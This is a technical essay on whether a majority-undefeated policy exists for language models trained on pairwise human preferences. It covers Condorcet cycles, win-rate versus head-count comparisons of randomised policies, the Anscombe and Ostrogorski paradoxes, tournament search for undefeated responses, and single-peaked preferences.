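# Whether a majority-undefeated policy always exists when pairwise preferences form cycles

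## Pairwise judgements, majority cycles and policies

A group can choose among several options by voting on them two at a time and letting the majority settle each pair. Social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, has examined this procedure since the eighteenth century. Companies that build AI systems now use a similar method when they show people two outputs of a language model, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. In both elections and AI training, majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If A, B and C are the only options, a majority will prefer some other option to whichever one the group picks.

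Majority cycles are awkward for anyone who wants the choice to rest on majority support. But a group need not settle on one fixed option. It could adopt a rule that gives different answers to different questions, or one that leaves part of the choice to chance. The question is whether there is always a rule that loses to no other rule.

### How comparisons train a language model

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, such as a question or a request to summarise an article, together with any earlier turns of the conversation. A response is one output the model could give to that prompt. A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, either a single response (a deterministic policy) or a probability distribution from which the response is drawn (a randomised policy). Most language models in ordinary use are randomised policies, since the same prompt entered twice will usually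 produce two different texts. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write a policy as a function π that takes a prompt x to a distribution π(· | x). This notation also covers deterministic policies, because a distribution can put all its weight on one response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of turning people's judgements into a policy. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Annotators could instead score each response or rank a longer list, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common kinds of feedback. One reason to use comparisons, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that numerical ratings tend to be inconsistent, and asking which of two outputs is better is a way to avoid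 this problem.

Nobody can collect comparisons for every text a model might produce. Developers therefore train a reward model, often a second language model that they have adapted to take in a prompt and a response and return a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a fixed prompt, it puts the probability that a person prefers response y to response z at

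P(y ≻ z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(y)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of ln 2 (about 0.69) gives two thirds.

Training then searches for the rewards that fit the recorded choices best. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity to minimise as a sum over all comparisons of

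log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))),

where y⁺ is the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one that the annotator rejected. If the chosen response has a reward two points higher than the other, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it has a reward two points lower, the comparison adds about 2.13. Lowering the sum therefore means moving chosen responses up and rejected ones down, as far as the other comparisons allow.

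In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn a high average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. To make InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI fine-tuned a language model, then built a reward model from human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning against that reward model.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses one reward per response for the whole population, but people disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper in this line of work, reports significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to rate consistently. One can treat such disagreement as noise around a common standard, as Halpern and colleagues say the usual methods implicitly do. But where people want different things, fitting one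 set of rewards amounts to holding an election without stating the voting rule. To see what a majority would accept, it helps to look directly at people's preferences instead of the reward model.

### Margins, winners and ties

Fix a prompt and a population of people. From here on, let P(y ≻ z) stand for the actual share of that population who prefer y to z, whether or not any formula fits it. The majority margin of y over z is

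M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y).

If the margin of y over z is positive, y beats z by majority; if it is negative, y loses to z; and if it is zero, they tie. The margin of z over y is the same number with its sign reversed.

Some people may be indifferent between two responses, and the margin leaves them out. Suppose that 40% prefer y, 30% prefer z and 30% are indifferent. The margin is 10 percentage points and y beats z, even though fewer than half of the people prefer it. Boehmer and Dierking (2026) count this way in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, ignoring indifferent voters in each contest. Another common convention gives each side half of the indifferent people, which makes the result 55% against 45%. The two conventions always agree on who wins, because y gets more than half under the second exactly when its margin is positive.

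A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response. There can be at most one, because two would each have to beat the other. It need not be the response with the most first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which A has eight first places, B seven, C six and D none. C is the Condorcet winner, by 13 votes to 8 against A, 11 to 10 against B and 14 to 7 against D. A is ranked last on the 13 ballots that don't rank it first, so it loses all three of its contests.

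An undefeated response only has to avoid losing, so its margin against every rival must be zero or more. Every Condorcet winner is undefeated, but with ties the reverse can fail. Electowiki's *Condorcet criterion* has a compact example with six voters. Three of them put A first and are indifferent among B1, B2 and B3. The other three put A last and rank the rest in rotation:

- B1, B2, B3, A
- B2, B3, B1, A
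- B3, B1, B2, A

A ties 3–3 with each rival. Among the others, B1 beats B2, B2 beats B3 and B3 beats B1, each time by 2 votes to 1. So A is the only undefeated option, although it beats none of its rivals. Several options can also be undefeated at once, in which case they all tie with one another.

Authors use these terms differently. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) calls an option that loses no contest a "weak Condorcet winner", while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* allows ties in its definition of a "Condorcet winner". The difference disappears when ties are impossible, for instance when an odd number of people each rank all the responses strictly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) assumes there are no ties for part of its analysis, partly because an odd number of strict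 rankings cannot produce one. Ties can occur when the number of people is even or when people may rate two responses as equally good, and then it matters whether a theorem guarantees an option that beats every other or only one that is undefeated.

### Condorcet's three groups

The standard example of a majority cycle goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet, who published his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions* in 1785. Three groups of equal size rank three responses as follows.

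| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | a | b | c |
| one third | b | c | a |
| one third | c | a | b |

The people who put a or c first prefer a to b, so a beats b by two thirds to one third. Those who put a or b first prefer b to c, and those who put b or c first prefer c to a, so b beats c and c beats a by the same margin. Each response wins one contest and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner and no undefeated response. A group that starts with a and keeps switching to whatever most of its members prefer will go to c, then to b, and then back to a.

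Each of these people has a consistent ranking from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that every voter therefore has a best option, while the majority has none. The cycle arises because a different pair of groups makes up the majority each time. Nobody with a consistent ranking could belong to all three majorities, because that person would have to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. In any cycle of three, then, each person agrees with at most two of the steps, so the shares of voters who agree with each step add up to at most 2 and can't all exceed two thirds. In Condorcet's example, each share is exactly two thirds.

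Pásztor and colleagues let the groups have any sizes and show that the majorities form a cycle when each group is smaller than half of the population. For example, if 40% of people put a first, 35% put b first and 25% put c first (with the same rankings as before), a beats b with 65%, b beats c with 75% and c beats a with 60%. If the group that puts a first grows to exactly half, with some people left in each of the other groups, a still beats b but ties with c, so a is undefeated but not a Condorcet winner. With one more supporter, a becomes a Condorcet winner.

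A reward model cannot reproduce the cycle. Matching Condorcet's two-thirds majorities under the Bradley-Terry formula would require r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) to each be about 0.69, but these differences always add up to zero.

### A cycle with a winner outside it

A Condorcet winner can exist even when majority preferences contain a cycle, as Liu and colleagues show with four responses. Each entry in their table, relettered here, is the percentage of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

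| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| b | 49 | – | 51 | 48 |
| c | 54 | 49 | – | 49 |
| d | 53 | 52 | 51 | – |

Response a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which is a cycle. But d narrowly beats all three, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. Majority preference therefore puts d first, even though it can't rank the other three.

A variation on Condorcet's groups produces the same pattern with wider margins. If we add a fourth response d that everybody ranks second, behind their own favourite, the cycle among a, b and c remains. But two thirds of people prefer d to a, because only those who rank a first disagree, and the same holds for b and c. So d is the Condorcet winner, although it is nobody's first choice. A compromise like this may exist even when the most popular responses form a cycle, but that can depend on whether anyone thought to include it among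 the candidates.

### From responses to policies

So far we have compared single responses to a single prompt. Developers, however, choose a policy, and the question is whether some policy is always undefeated. Pásztor and colleagues consider the choice straightforward when every prompt has a Condorcet winner, because the best policy always gives that response. When preferences are cyclic, they write, optimality becomes ill-defined because no single policy can dominate all others. But a policy can be undefeated if it only ties with others, so an undefeated policy could exist even when no policy is dominant.

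The answer depends partly on which policies are allowed, because allowing more policies adds both candidates that might be undefeated and rivals that might beat them. Ten prompts with three possible responses each give 59,049 deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. Social choice theorists have studied randomised choices of this kind as maximal lotteries. In other settings, the choice is an assignment of people to jobs or partners, and the participants themselves may vote, as in the theory of popular matchings.

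The answer also depends on how a majority compares two policies. In Condorcet's example with three groups, suppose one policy chooses between a and b by a fair coin toss and another always gives c. One method is to draw a response from each policy, ask a random person which is better, and average the results. Two thirds of people prefer c to a and one third prefer c to b, so the two policies tie. Another method is to ask each person which policy they would rather have. People who rank a first prefer both a and b to c, so they choose the coin toss, while people who rank c first choose c. The majority then depends on the people who rank b first, c second and a last, but their ranking alone doesn't determine their choice, because the coin toss gives them either their best or their worst response and c guarantees the middle one.

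## First choice: what it means for a majority to prefer one policy to another

The two ways of comparing policies, by single draws and as wholes, need separate names. A policy that no rival beats in one sense can lose in the other, and an undefeated policy is guaranteed to exist in only one of them.

### Win rates and head counts

A win rate rests on judgements of single responses. Draw a prompt x from the prompts that users send, draw y from policy π and z from policy π′, then ask a random person which response is better. The win rate of π against π′ is the probability that this person picks y, with indifference counting as half:

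P(π ≻ π′) = E_x [ Σ_y Σ_z π(y | x) π′(z | x) P_x(y ≻ z) ].

E_x is the average over prompts, and P_x(y ≻ z) includes half of the people who are indifferent between y and z. Policy π beats π′ in win rate if the result is above one half.

On a single prompt, the same comparison can be made with majority margins. Suppose one policy draws its response from a distribution p and the other from q. The expected majority margin is the sum of the margins M(y, z), each weighted by p(y)q(z), and the win rate is one half plus half of that sum. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) credits Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) with extending majority comparison in this way from single options to lotteries, the social choice term for probability distributions over options.

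In a head count, each person has one vote. Person i assigns a utility u_i(x, y) to each response and values a policy at the average utility of the responses it produces, U_i(π). Person i votes for π if U_i(π) > U_i(π′), votes for π′ if U_i(π) < U_i(π′), and abstains if the two are equal. The policy with more votes wins. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, says the standard approach in the literature is to assume that voters compare lotteries by expected utility. The head count doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's, since doubling all of a person's utilities leaves their vote unchanged.

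The two definitions differ only in whether they average before or after taking the sign of a utility difference. Let sgn(t) be +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether t is positive, zero or negative. A head count sums sgn(U_i(π) − U_i(π′)) over all people, so each person first averages over prompts and responses and then casts a whole vote. A win rate takes sgn(u_i(x, y) − u_i(x, z)) for each prompt and pair of sampled responses, and then averages. The two comparisons can differ only if a policy randomises or there are several prompts. Otherwise there is nothing to average, and both reduce to the majority margin between two responses.

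An example from Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, shows how far apart they can get. A hundred delegates rank four budget proposals:

| Delegates | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C | D |
| 20 | B | A | C | D |
| 45 | C | A | D | B |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. An even lottery over A and C has a win rate of 57.5% against B, because a random delegate prefers A to B with probability 70% and C to B with probability 45%.

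In a head count, the 45 delegates who rank C first vote for the lottery because they prefer both of its outcomes to B. The 30 delegates in the second and fourth rows vote for B because they prefer it to both outcomes. The other 25 would get either their first or third choice from the lottery, while B guarantees their second. If they dislike the gamble, B wins by 55 to 45, and if they like it, the lottery wins by 70 to 30. The rankings are therefore enough to determine the win rate but not the head count.

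### Why randomising does not help in a head count

Suppose a policy gives response y with some positive probability p(y) on a prompt, and suppose another response z beats y by majority. Change the policy in one respect only: whenever it would have given y, it now gives z. Person i's expected utility on that prompt changes by

p(y) · (u_i(z) − u_i(y)).

Since p(y) is positive, this benefits exactly the people who prefer z to y and harms exactly those who prefer y to z. The vote between the new policy and the old one is therefore the same as the vote between z and y, and the new policy wins. The size of p(y) doesn't affect the result. If the policy gives y only once in a thousand draws, the change makes a tiny difference to everybody, but each person who prefers one policy to the other still casts a full vote.

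So a policy that is undefeated in a head count can only use undefeated responses. If a prompt has no undefeated response, as happens whenever all the responses form a cycle like Condorcet's, no randomised policy is undefeated either. With Condorcet's three groups, the policy that gives a, b and c with probability one third each loses to one that gives c with probability two thirds and b with probability one third. Two thirds of people vote for the second policy because it replaces a with c, which they prefer.

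The same change does not improve the win rate. Drawing c instead of a helps when the other policy draws a, because c beats a, but hurts when the other policy draws b, because b beats c. These effects cancel, so the new policy ties with the old one. Every policy ties with the even lottery over a, b and c, so that lottery is undefeated in win rate. A classical theorem from game theory guarantees that a policy undefeated in win rate exists for any finite set of responses.

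Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, proves the negative result for head counts by splitting lotteries into parts. People prefer an option to a mixture of it and an alternative exactly when they prefer it to the alternative, so a lottery over two options loses to whichever of them wins the direct contest. He then treats a lottery over three options as a lottery between one fixed option and a lottery over the other two. It therefore loses to a simpler lottery, which in turn loses to a fixed option.

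Zeckhauser allows for one exception, since a lottery over several undefeated options might also be undefeated, but it need not be. Aziz (2015), in *Condorcet's Paradox and the Median Voter Theorem for Randomised Social Choice*, shows that the paradox persists for randomised outcomes even if each person merely sorts the options into good and bad. Suppose that each of three people approves of a different one of three responses and is indifferent between the other two. Every pair of responses then ties at one vote each with one abstention, so no response defeats another. But any policy gives at least one response a positive probability, and dividing that probability between the other two responses produces a policy that wins by two votes to one. Every policy, deterministic or randomised, is therefore defeated. In win rate, however, all the margins are zero, so every policy is undefeated.

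### A lottery that beats the Condorcet winner

Even when there is a Condorcet winner, comparing policies by head count doesn't guarantee an undefeated policy. Here are three people's utilities for three responses, with their expected utility from an even lottery over a and b in the last column.

| Person | a | y | b | Lottery over a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
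| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Response y beats a with the votes of persons 2 and 3, and it beats b with the votes of persons 1 and 3, so y is the Condorcet winner. By the argument about shifting probability, any policy that sometimes gives a or b loses to one that gives y instead, so only the policy that always gives y could be undefeated. But persons 1 and 2 each expect 0.5 from the lottery and 0.1 from y, so the lottery beats y by two votes to one. Therefore no policy is undefeated, even though majority preferences among the three responses contain no cycle.

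By win rate, y beats the same lottery with a score of two thirds, because two of the three people prefer y to a and two of the three prefer y to b. Persons 1 and 2 each like one outcome of the lottery much more than y and the other slightly less. For each of them, the win rate counts one judgement for the lottery and one for y, however strong each preference is. In a head count, each person weighs the large gain against the small loss before voting.

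Zeckhauser's example is a club with 101 members that must choose one entertainment for everybody. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans like the musical only slightly more than each other's favorite. The musical is the Condorcet winner, by 51 to 50 in each contest, but an even lottery over football and ballet beats it by 100 to 1. If somebody then proposes replacing football in the lottery with the musical, 51 members agree. A different group of 51 would then agree to replace the ballet with the musical too, which returns the club to the musical. Majority preferences therefore cycle once lotteries are allowed as policies, even though they don't cycle among the three entertainments.

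Suppose there are three people and the Condorcet winner is a middle option. It is one person's favourite, while the other two prefer opposite extremes and each rank the other's favourite last. Set each person's utility at 100 for their best option and 0 for their worst. Some lottery over the extremes beats the middle option if its utilities for the two people at the extremes add up to less than 100, and none does if they add up to more. In one of Zeckhauser's examples, these utilities are 40 and 20. One person then accepts any lottery with more than a 40% chance of the left option, and the other accepts any with more than a 20% chance of the right one, so every lottery with between 40% and 80% on the left option beats the middle. In another example, the utilities are 70 and 60, and no lottery can satisfy both people. Zeckhauser links this to risk aversion, arguing that a compromise holds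 if people are unwilling to gamble on getting their worst outcome.

The club's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can go on a line (football, musical, ballet) so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner among fixed options when the number of voters is odd. Aziz proves a randomised version of this guarantee, but the club is a counterexample to any such version if people judge lotteries by expected utility and may have any utilities that fit their rankings.

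### Several prompts and no cycle on any of them

Head counts can also fail without randomisation. Suppose a policy answers three prompts, each with yes (1) or no (0), and five people judge it by how many of its answers they agree with. Two possible answers can't form a cycle, so each prompt on its own has a clear majority.

| Person | Ideal answers | Agreements with 111 | Agreements with 000 |
|---|---|---|---|
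| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 111 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 111 | 3 | 0 |

Three of the five people want a yes on each prompt. A policy that answers no to any prompt therefore loses, three votes to two, to the same policy with that answer switched to yes. The argument about shifting probability works on one prompt at a time, so it extends this result to policies that randomise. That leaves only 111, the policy that always answers yes. But persons 1, 2 and 3 each agree with 000 on two prompts and with 111 on one, so 000 beats 111 by three votes to two, and no policy is undefeated.

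By win rate, 111 beats 000 with 3/5. The five people make three judgements each, and nine of the fifteen favour yes. Persons 4 and 5 account for six of the nine. A head count ignores strength of preference, so 000 wins by three votes to two, even though persons 4 and 5 support 111 more strongly than the other three oppose it.

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same five voters to introduce a problem much older than language models. When voters decide several issues at once, the obvious approach is to follow the majority on each. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe with the paradox that more than half of the voters may then disagree with the outcome on more than half of the issues. In that case, the exact opposite of the outcome would beat it in a vote,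 as 000 does here.

Ostrogorski's paradox is broader because, in Baharav and colleagues' definition, it occurs when the issue-by-issue majority loses to at least one rival, whether or not that rival is its exact opposite. The paradox goes back to a 1902 work by Ostrogorski. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), he supported procedures inspired by direct democracy in that work and pointed out fallacies in representation through parties. If voters choose between two parties by counting the issues on which they agree with each, the winner may hold the minority view on most issues. Among the five people above, a party that answered "no" to every prompt would win the election, even though a majority would vote "yes" in a referendum on each one.

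Large majorities rule these paradoxes out. If 000 beats 111, less than half of the population prefers 111. Those supporters may agree with 111 on every prompt, but people who prefer 000 agree with it on less than half of the prompts, and people who abstain agree with it on exactly half. Average agreement with 111 must therefore be below 75%. So if the majorities average at least 75% across the prompts, 111 can't lose to its exact opposite. This result is known as Wagner's rule of three-fourths. In the example, the majorities average only 60%. *The Price of Majority Support* mentions a generalisation in which an average majority of 1 − α/2 prevents a share α of voters from disagreeing with the majority outcome on most issues. For example, an average majority of 90% keeps that share below 20%.

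However, an average of 75% doesn't guarantee that 111 is undefeated, because a rival may differ from it on only a few prompts, and then only people's views on those prompts affect the vote. As Baharav and colleagues point out, the majority must be at least 75% on each prompt for the argument to cover every possible selection of prompts. It then also covers randomised rivals, because answering no with probability 30% has the same effect on people's totals as answering no for certain on a prompt with 30% of the weight.

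Similar views among voters can also prevent Anscombe's paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that the paradox cannot occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41% of the issues. The example doesn't meet this condition, because persons 1 and 2 differ on two of the three prompts. Without such a restriction, the paradox is always possible unless the number of voters or issues is small, according to work by Deb and Kelsey that the paper cites.

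Another sufficient condition concerns the pattern of people's views. A set of views has the single-switch property if one can reorder the prompts, and swap yes and no on some of them, so that each person's yeses form an unbroken block that starts at the first prompt or ends at the last. For example, the prompts might lie on a left-right axis, with left-wing people saying yes from the left end up to some point and right-wing people saying yes from some point to the right end. Baharav and colleagues show that if the views have this property and everyone gives the prompts the same weights, the issue-by-issue majority is undefeated. Their test for the property takes time proportional to the number of people multiplied by the number of prompts, whereas testing directly for an undefeated combination of answers is computationally hard in general. However, the probability that random yes/no views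 have this property tends to zero as the numbers of people and prompts grow. In the example, the views of persons 1 to 4 are enough to violate it.

### How people judge lotteries

These failures might come from assuming that people maximise expected utility. Economists have long known of experiments in which people don't, most famously the Allais paradox. Fishburn developed a more general theory in which utility attaches to pairs of options. Person i has a number φ_i(y, z) that is positive if they prefer y to z, with φ_i(z, y) = −φ_i(y, z). They prefer one lottery to another if the average of φ_i over independent draws from the two is positive. Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ_i(y, z) = u_i(y) − u_i(z).

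If φ_i can only be +1, 0 or −1, a person prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the better of the two draws. Adding each person's expected φ_i over the population gives the expected majority margin. A win rate therefore sums individual judgements about lotteries, with each person weighted in proportion to how often they would prefer one draw to the other.

Counting how many people prefer each lottery still fails when they judge lotteries in this way. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, notes that when no Condorcet winner exists, and each voter compares lotteries directly instead of the comparison being averaged over voters, then for every lottery, some majority prefers another. This holds whether voters prefer the lottery whose draw is more likely to be better or require a lottery to be better for every utility function that fits their ranking. Moving probability from y to z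 improves the lottery by both standards for everyone who prefers z to y. The failure comes from counting whole votes, and changing how each voter judges risk doesn't remove it.

Brandl and Brandt give a theoretical case for adding judgements up. They start from two of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective preferences. If everybody prefers one lottery to another, the group should too, and the group's preferences among any set of options and their mixtures should depend only on individuals' preferences among them. They also require that all people count equally, but not that the group's preferences be transitive. If people may rank the options in any way, the only rule that meets these conditions compares lotteries by expected majority margin, and individuals must prefer the lottery whose draw is more likely to be better. If individuals instead maximise expected utility, a rule of this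 kind exists only if each person divides the options into two classes, and it then amounts to approval voting.

Majority preference between policies can be cyclic even in a population of one. Suppose that a person ranks nine responses from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Policy A draws evenly from the responses ranked 2, 4 and 9, policy B from those ranked 1, 6 and 8, and policy C from those ranked 3, 5 and 7. Each pairing of policies has nine equally likely pairs of draws. A beats B in five of them, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Brandl and Brandt call this kind of cycle, which requires no disagreement between people, the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. A majority-undefeated policy still exists here, since always giving the response ranked 9 beats all three policies. But because such cycles are possible, a series of wins over earlier versions of a model doesn't prove overall progress.

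### Which comparison to use

Alignment methods that work directly with pairwise preferences use win rates. The best known is Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues describe as training two language models against each other, each to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer. Halpern and colleagues define one policy as better than another if its win rate, averaged over prompts, is above one half, and note that several later methods also search for an equilibrium of the Nash learning game. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries, the distributions that are undefeated in win rate.

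This choice has practical advantages. A developer can estimate win rates from the comparisons that annotators already make, without asking how strongly anyone feels. Each prompt can also be treated separately, because a policy that is undefeated on each prompt is undefeated on average, so one difficult prompt can't affect the result for the others. And the comparison matches a common situation, in which many different people each send a few prompts and see one response to each.

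It has the weakness shown by Zeckhauser's club. A policy can have a high win rate because most people find its responses slightly better most of the time, even if they find the remaining responses far worse. Zeckhauser argued that ruling out lotteries could let the centre dominate when the left and right together would rather gamble on the extremes. Someone who uses the same model every day, and would have to live with a replacement, has reason to judge a model as a whole. If users could vote on whether to replace the model, a head count would predict the result, and the model might still be replaced despite a high win rate.

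But ordinary comparison data don't contain enough information for a head count. The result depends on how strongly people feel and, with several prompts, also on which people hold which combinations of views. Suppose three people want 111 and two want 000. As with the five people in the earlier example, 60% want a yes on every prompt, and the win rate of 111 against 000 is 3/5. In this population, however, 111 wins every head count by three votes to two. A developer who knows only the percentages for each prompt can't tell the two populations apart.

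## Looking for a single response that no rival beats

For a single prompt and a policy that always gives the same response, win rates and head counts agree, so a response is undefeated if it has a margin of zero or more against every rival. If one exists, it appears in a complete table of margins as a row without negative entries. But filling in the table can take a lot of work, since a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and each pair may require asking hundreds of people to compare two texts. It therefore helps to know how few pairs are enough, and when an undefeated response must exist.

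### The knock-out and the check

Suppose there are m responses and no ties. A knock-out tournament, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, leaves one survivor after m − 1 comparisons. Every other response has lost a comparison, so only the survivor can be undefeated. The next step is to compare the survivor with each rival it has not yet met. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses to any of them, no response is undefeated.

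The layout of the tournament affects how many comparisons the check needs. If a few preliminary contests reduce the field to a power of two and the rest of the tournament is played in rounds, the survivor wins at least ⌊log₂ m⌋ contests, where the brackets mean rounding down. At most m − 1 − ⌊log₂ m⌋ rivals then remain to be checked, so the total is at most 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 comparisons, or 192 for a hundred responses. Dey (2016) credits this count to Balasubramanian and colleagues (1997) in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* and notes that no method can guarantee an answer with fewer comparisons.

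Here is a table for five responses. Each entry is the percentage of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 42 | 38 | 57 | 45 |
| b | 58 | – | 54 | 63 | 44 |
| c | 62 | 46 | – | 52 | 61 |
| d | 43 | 37 | 48 | – | 40 |
| e | 55 | 56 | 39 | 60 | – |

Five responses need one preliminary contest, say between d and e, which e wins with 60%. In the semi-finals, b beats a with 58% and c beats e with 61%. In the final, b beats c with 54%. In the two remaining comparisons involving b, it beats d with 63% but loses to e, with only 44% preferring b. These six of the ten possible comparisons show that no response is undefeated. If 56% had preferred b to e, the same six comparisons would have shown that b was the Condorcet winner.

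Ties complicate the search because a response that ties has not lost and could still be undefeated. In the earlier example, A ties with B1, B2 and B3, while B1 beats B2, B2 beats B3 and B3 beats B1. Suppose the tournament takes them in the order B1, A, B2, B3 and keeps the current leader after a tie. B1 ties with A and stays, beats B2, and then loses to B3. B3 fails the final check because it loses to B2, but the tournament has already dropped A, which is undefeated. A correct search eliminates a response only when it loses. It picks any response that has not yet lost, compares it with the rivals it has not met, and moves on to another if that response loses.

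Finding a single response that no rival beats can take far more comparisons. Suppose half the responses each lose to exactly one member of the other half and tie with everything else. Ruling out such a response requires finding its one defeat, which may come in the last comparison. With a hundred responses, that could mean 50 comparisons for each of 50 responses, or 2,500 in all.

Pairwise comparisons are the right kind of data for finding a response that no rival beats, but they would not be enough to find the response that the most people rank first. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* proves that if people only ever rank some of the m responses at a time, even all but one, no method can guarantee more than a 1/m chance of naming that response, which is no better than picking at random.

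### Computing the top cycle

If the check fails, the comparisons can still narrow the choice to the top cycle, the smallest non-empty set of responses in which each member beats every response outside it. The survivor of the knock-out always belongs to this set, because a member can lose only to another member. The other members are the responses that beat the survivor, the responses that beat any of those, and so on until there are no new ones to add. In the table, e beats b and c beats e, while a and d beat none of the three, so the top cycle is {b, c, e}.

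The method works because any response that beats a member of the top cycle must also be a member. When the process stops, no outsider beats anything in the set, so without ties every member beats every outsider. If ties are possible, the method must also add responses that tie with a member. The top cycle can then contain both an undefeated response and responses that lose. In the example with A and the three Bs, the top cycle contains all four.

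When the table is complete and has no ties, there is a quicker way to find the top cycle. Liu and colleagues sort the responses by the number of rivals they beat. Members of the top cycle come first in this order, because each beats every outsider, whereas an outsider can beat only other outsiders. The top cycle is therefore the first k responses, where k is the smallest number for which they beat all the rest. The win counts are enough to find k. With n responses in total, the first k share k(k − 1)/2 wins from contests among themselves, so they beat all the others exactly when their wins add up to k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k). In the table, b, c and e have three wins each, a has one and d has none. The required total is four wins for k = 1, seven for k = 2 and nine for k = 3. The first response has only three wins and the first two have six, but b, c and e have nine together, so they form the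 top cycle.

Finding the top cycle sometimes requires filling in all or nearly all of the table. Dey proves that the number of comparisons needed can grow with the square of n, the number of responses. If the top cycle has at most some fixed number of members, however, a method in the same paper needs only on the order of n log n comparisons.

### When majority preferences contain no cycle

An undefeated response exists whenever majority preferences contain no cycle. To find one, we can start with any response and repeatedly move to one that beats the current one, stopping when none does. We can't return to an earlier response, because the steps in between would form a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. This holds even if some responses tie. Without ties, the undefeated response is a Condorcet winner.

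Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures majority preferences if y has a higher reward than z whenever y beats z. They prove that, without ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle. A cycle rules it out because rewards can't keep rising all the way round. If there is no cycle, a Condorcet winner must exist, and it gets the highest reward. The remaining responses contain no cycle either, so they have a Condorcet winner of their own, which gets the next highest reward. Repeating this step ranks all the responses and matches every majority.

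When some responses tie, the same construction of setting aside an undefeated response each time still gives a higher reward to the winner of every pair that doesn't tie. But it may have to give tied responses different rewards. If a ties with b, b ties with c, and a beats c, no reward can be equal within each tied pair and still put a above c.

The theorem concerns only the order of the rewards. It doesn't require them to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and it doesn't establish whether training would find such an order.

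If there are no ties, checking groups of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more responses, including x, y and z, where x beats y and y beats z. If z beats x, these three form a shorter cycle. If x beats z, leaving out y produces a shorter cycle. Either way, the original cycle was not the shortest. The five responses in the table form ten groups of three, and only b, c and e form a cycle.

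This shortcut does not work if responses can tie. For example, four people might rank four responses abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, from best to worst. By three votes to one, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. But a ties with c and b ties with d, so no three responses form a cycle, even though every response loses to another.

For model outputs, acyclicity requires that the population's overall judgements not form a cycle, however much individuals disagree. A developer can verify this only by collecting comparisons. The conditions that follow concern individual preferences, so a developer can judge how plausible they are from the kind of responses people are comparing and why they disagree.

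### Responses on a line

The best-known condition is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. As in Zeckhauser's club, the options lie on a shared line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, which can be anywhere on the line.

Suppose nine people compare summaries of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. Two like 50 words best, two like 100, one likes 200, one likes 400 and three like 800. The median favourite is 200 words, the fifth when the nine are arranged from shortest to longest. Against any shorter summary, the 200-word summary has the support of the five people whose favourite is 200 words or longer, because the shorter summary is further below their favourite. Against any longer summary, it has the support of the five whose favourite is 200 words or shorter. The 200-word summary is therefore the Condorcet winner, though only one person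 likes it best.

The same argument works for any odd number of people. With an even number, there are two middle favourites. At least half of the people support each one against any rival, so both are undefeated.

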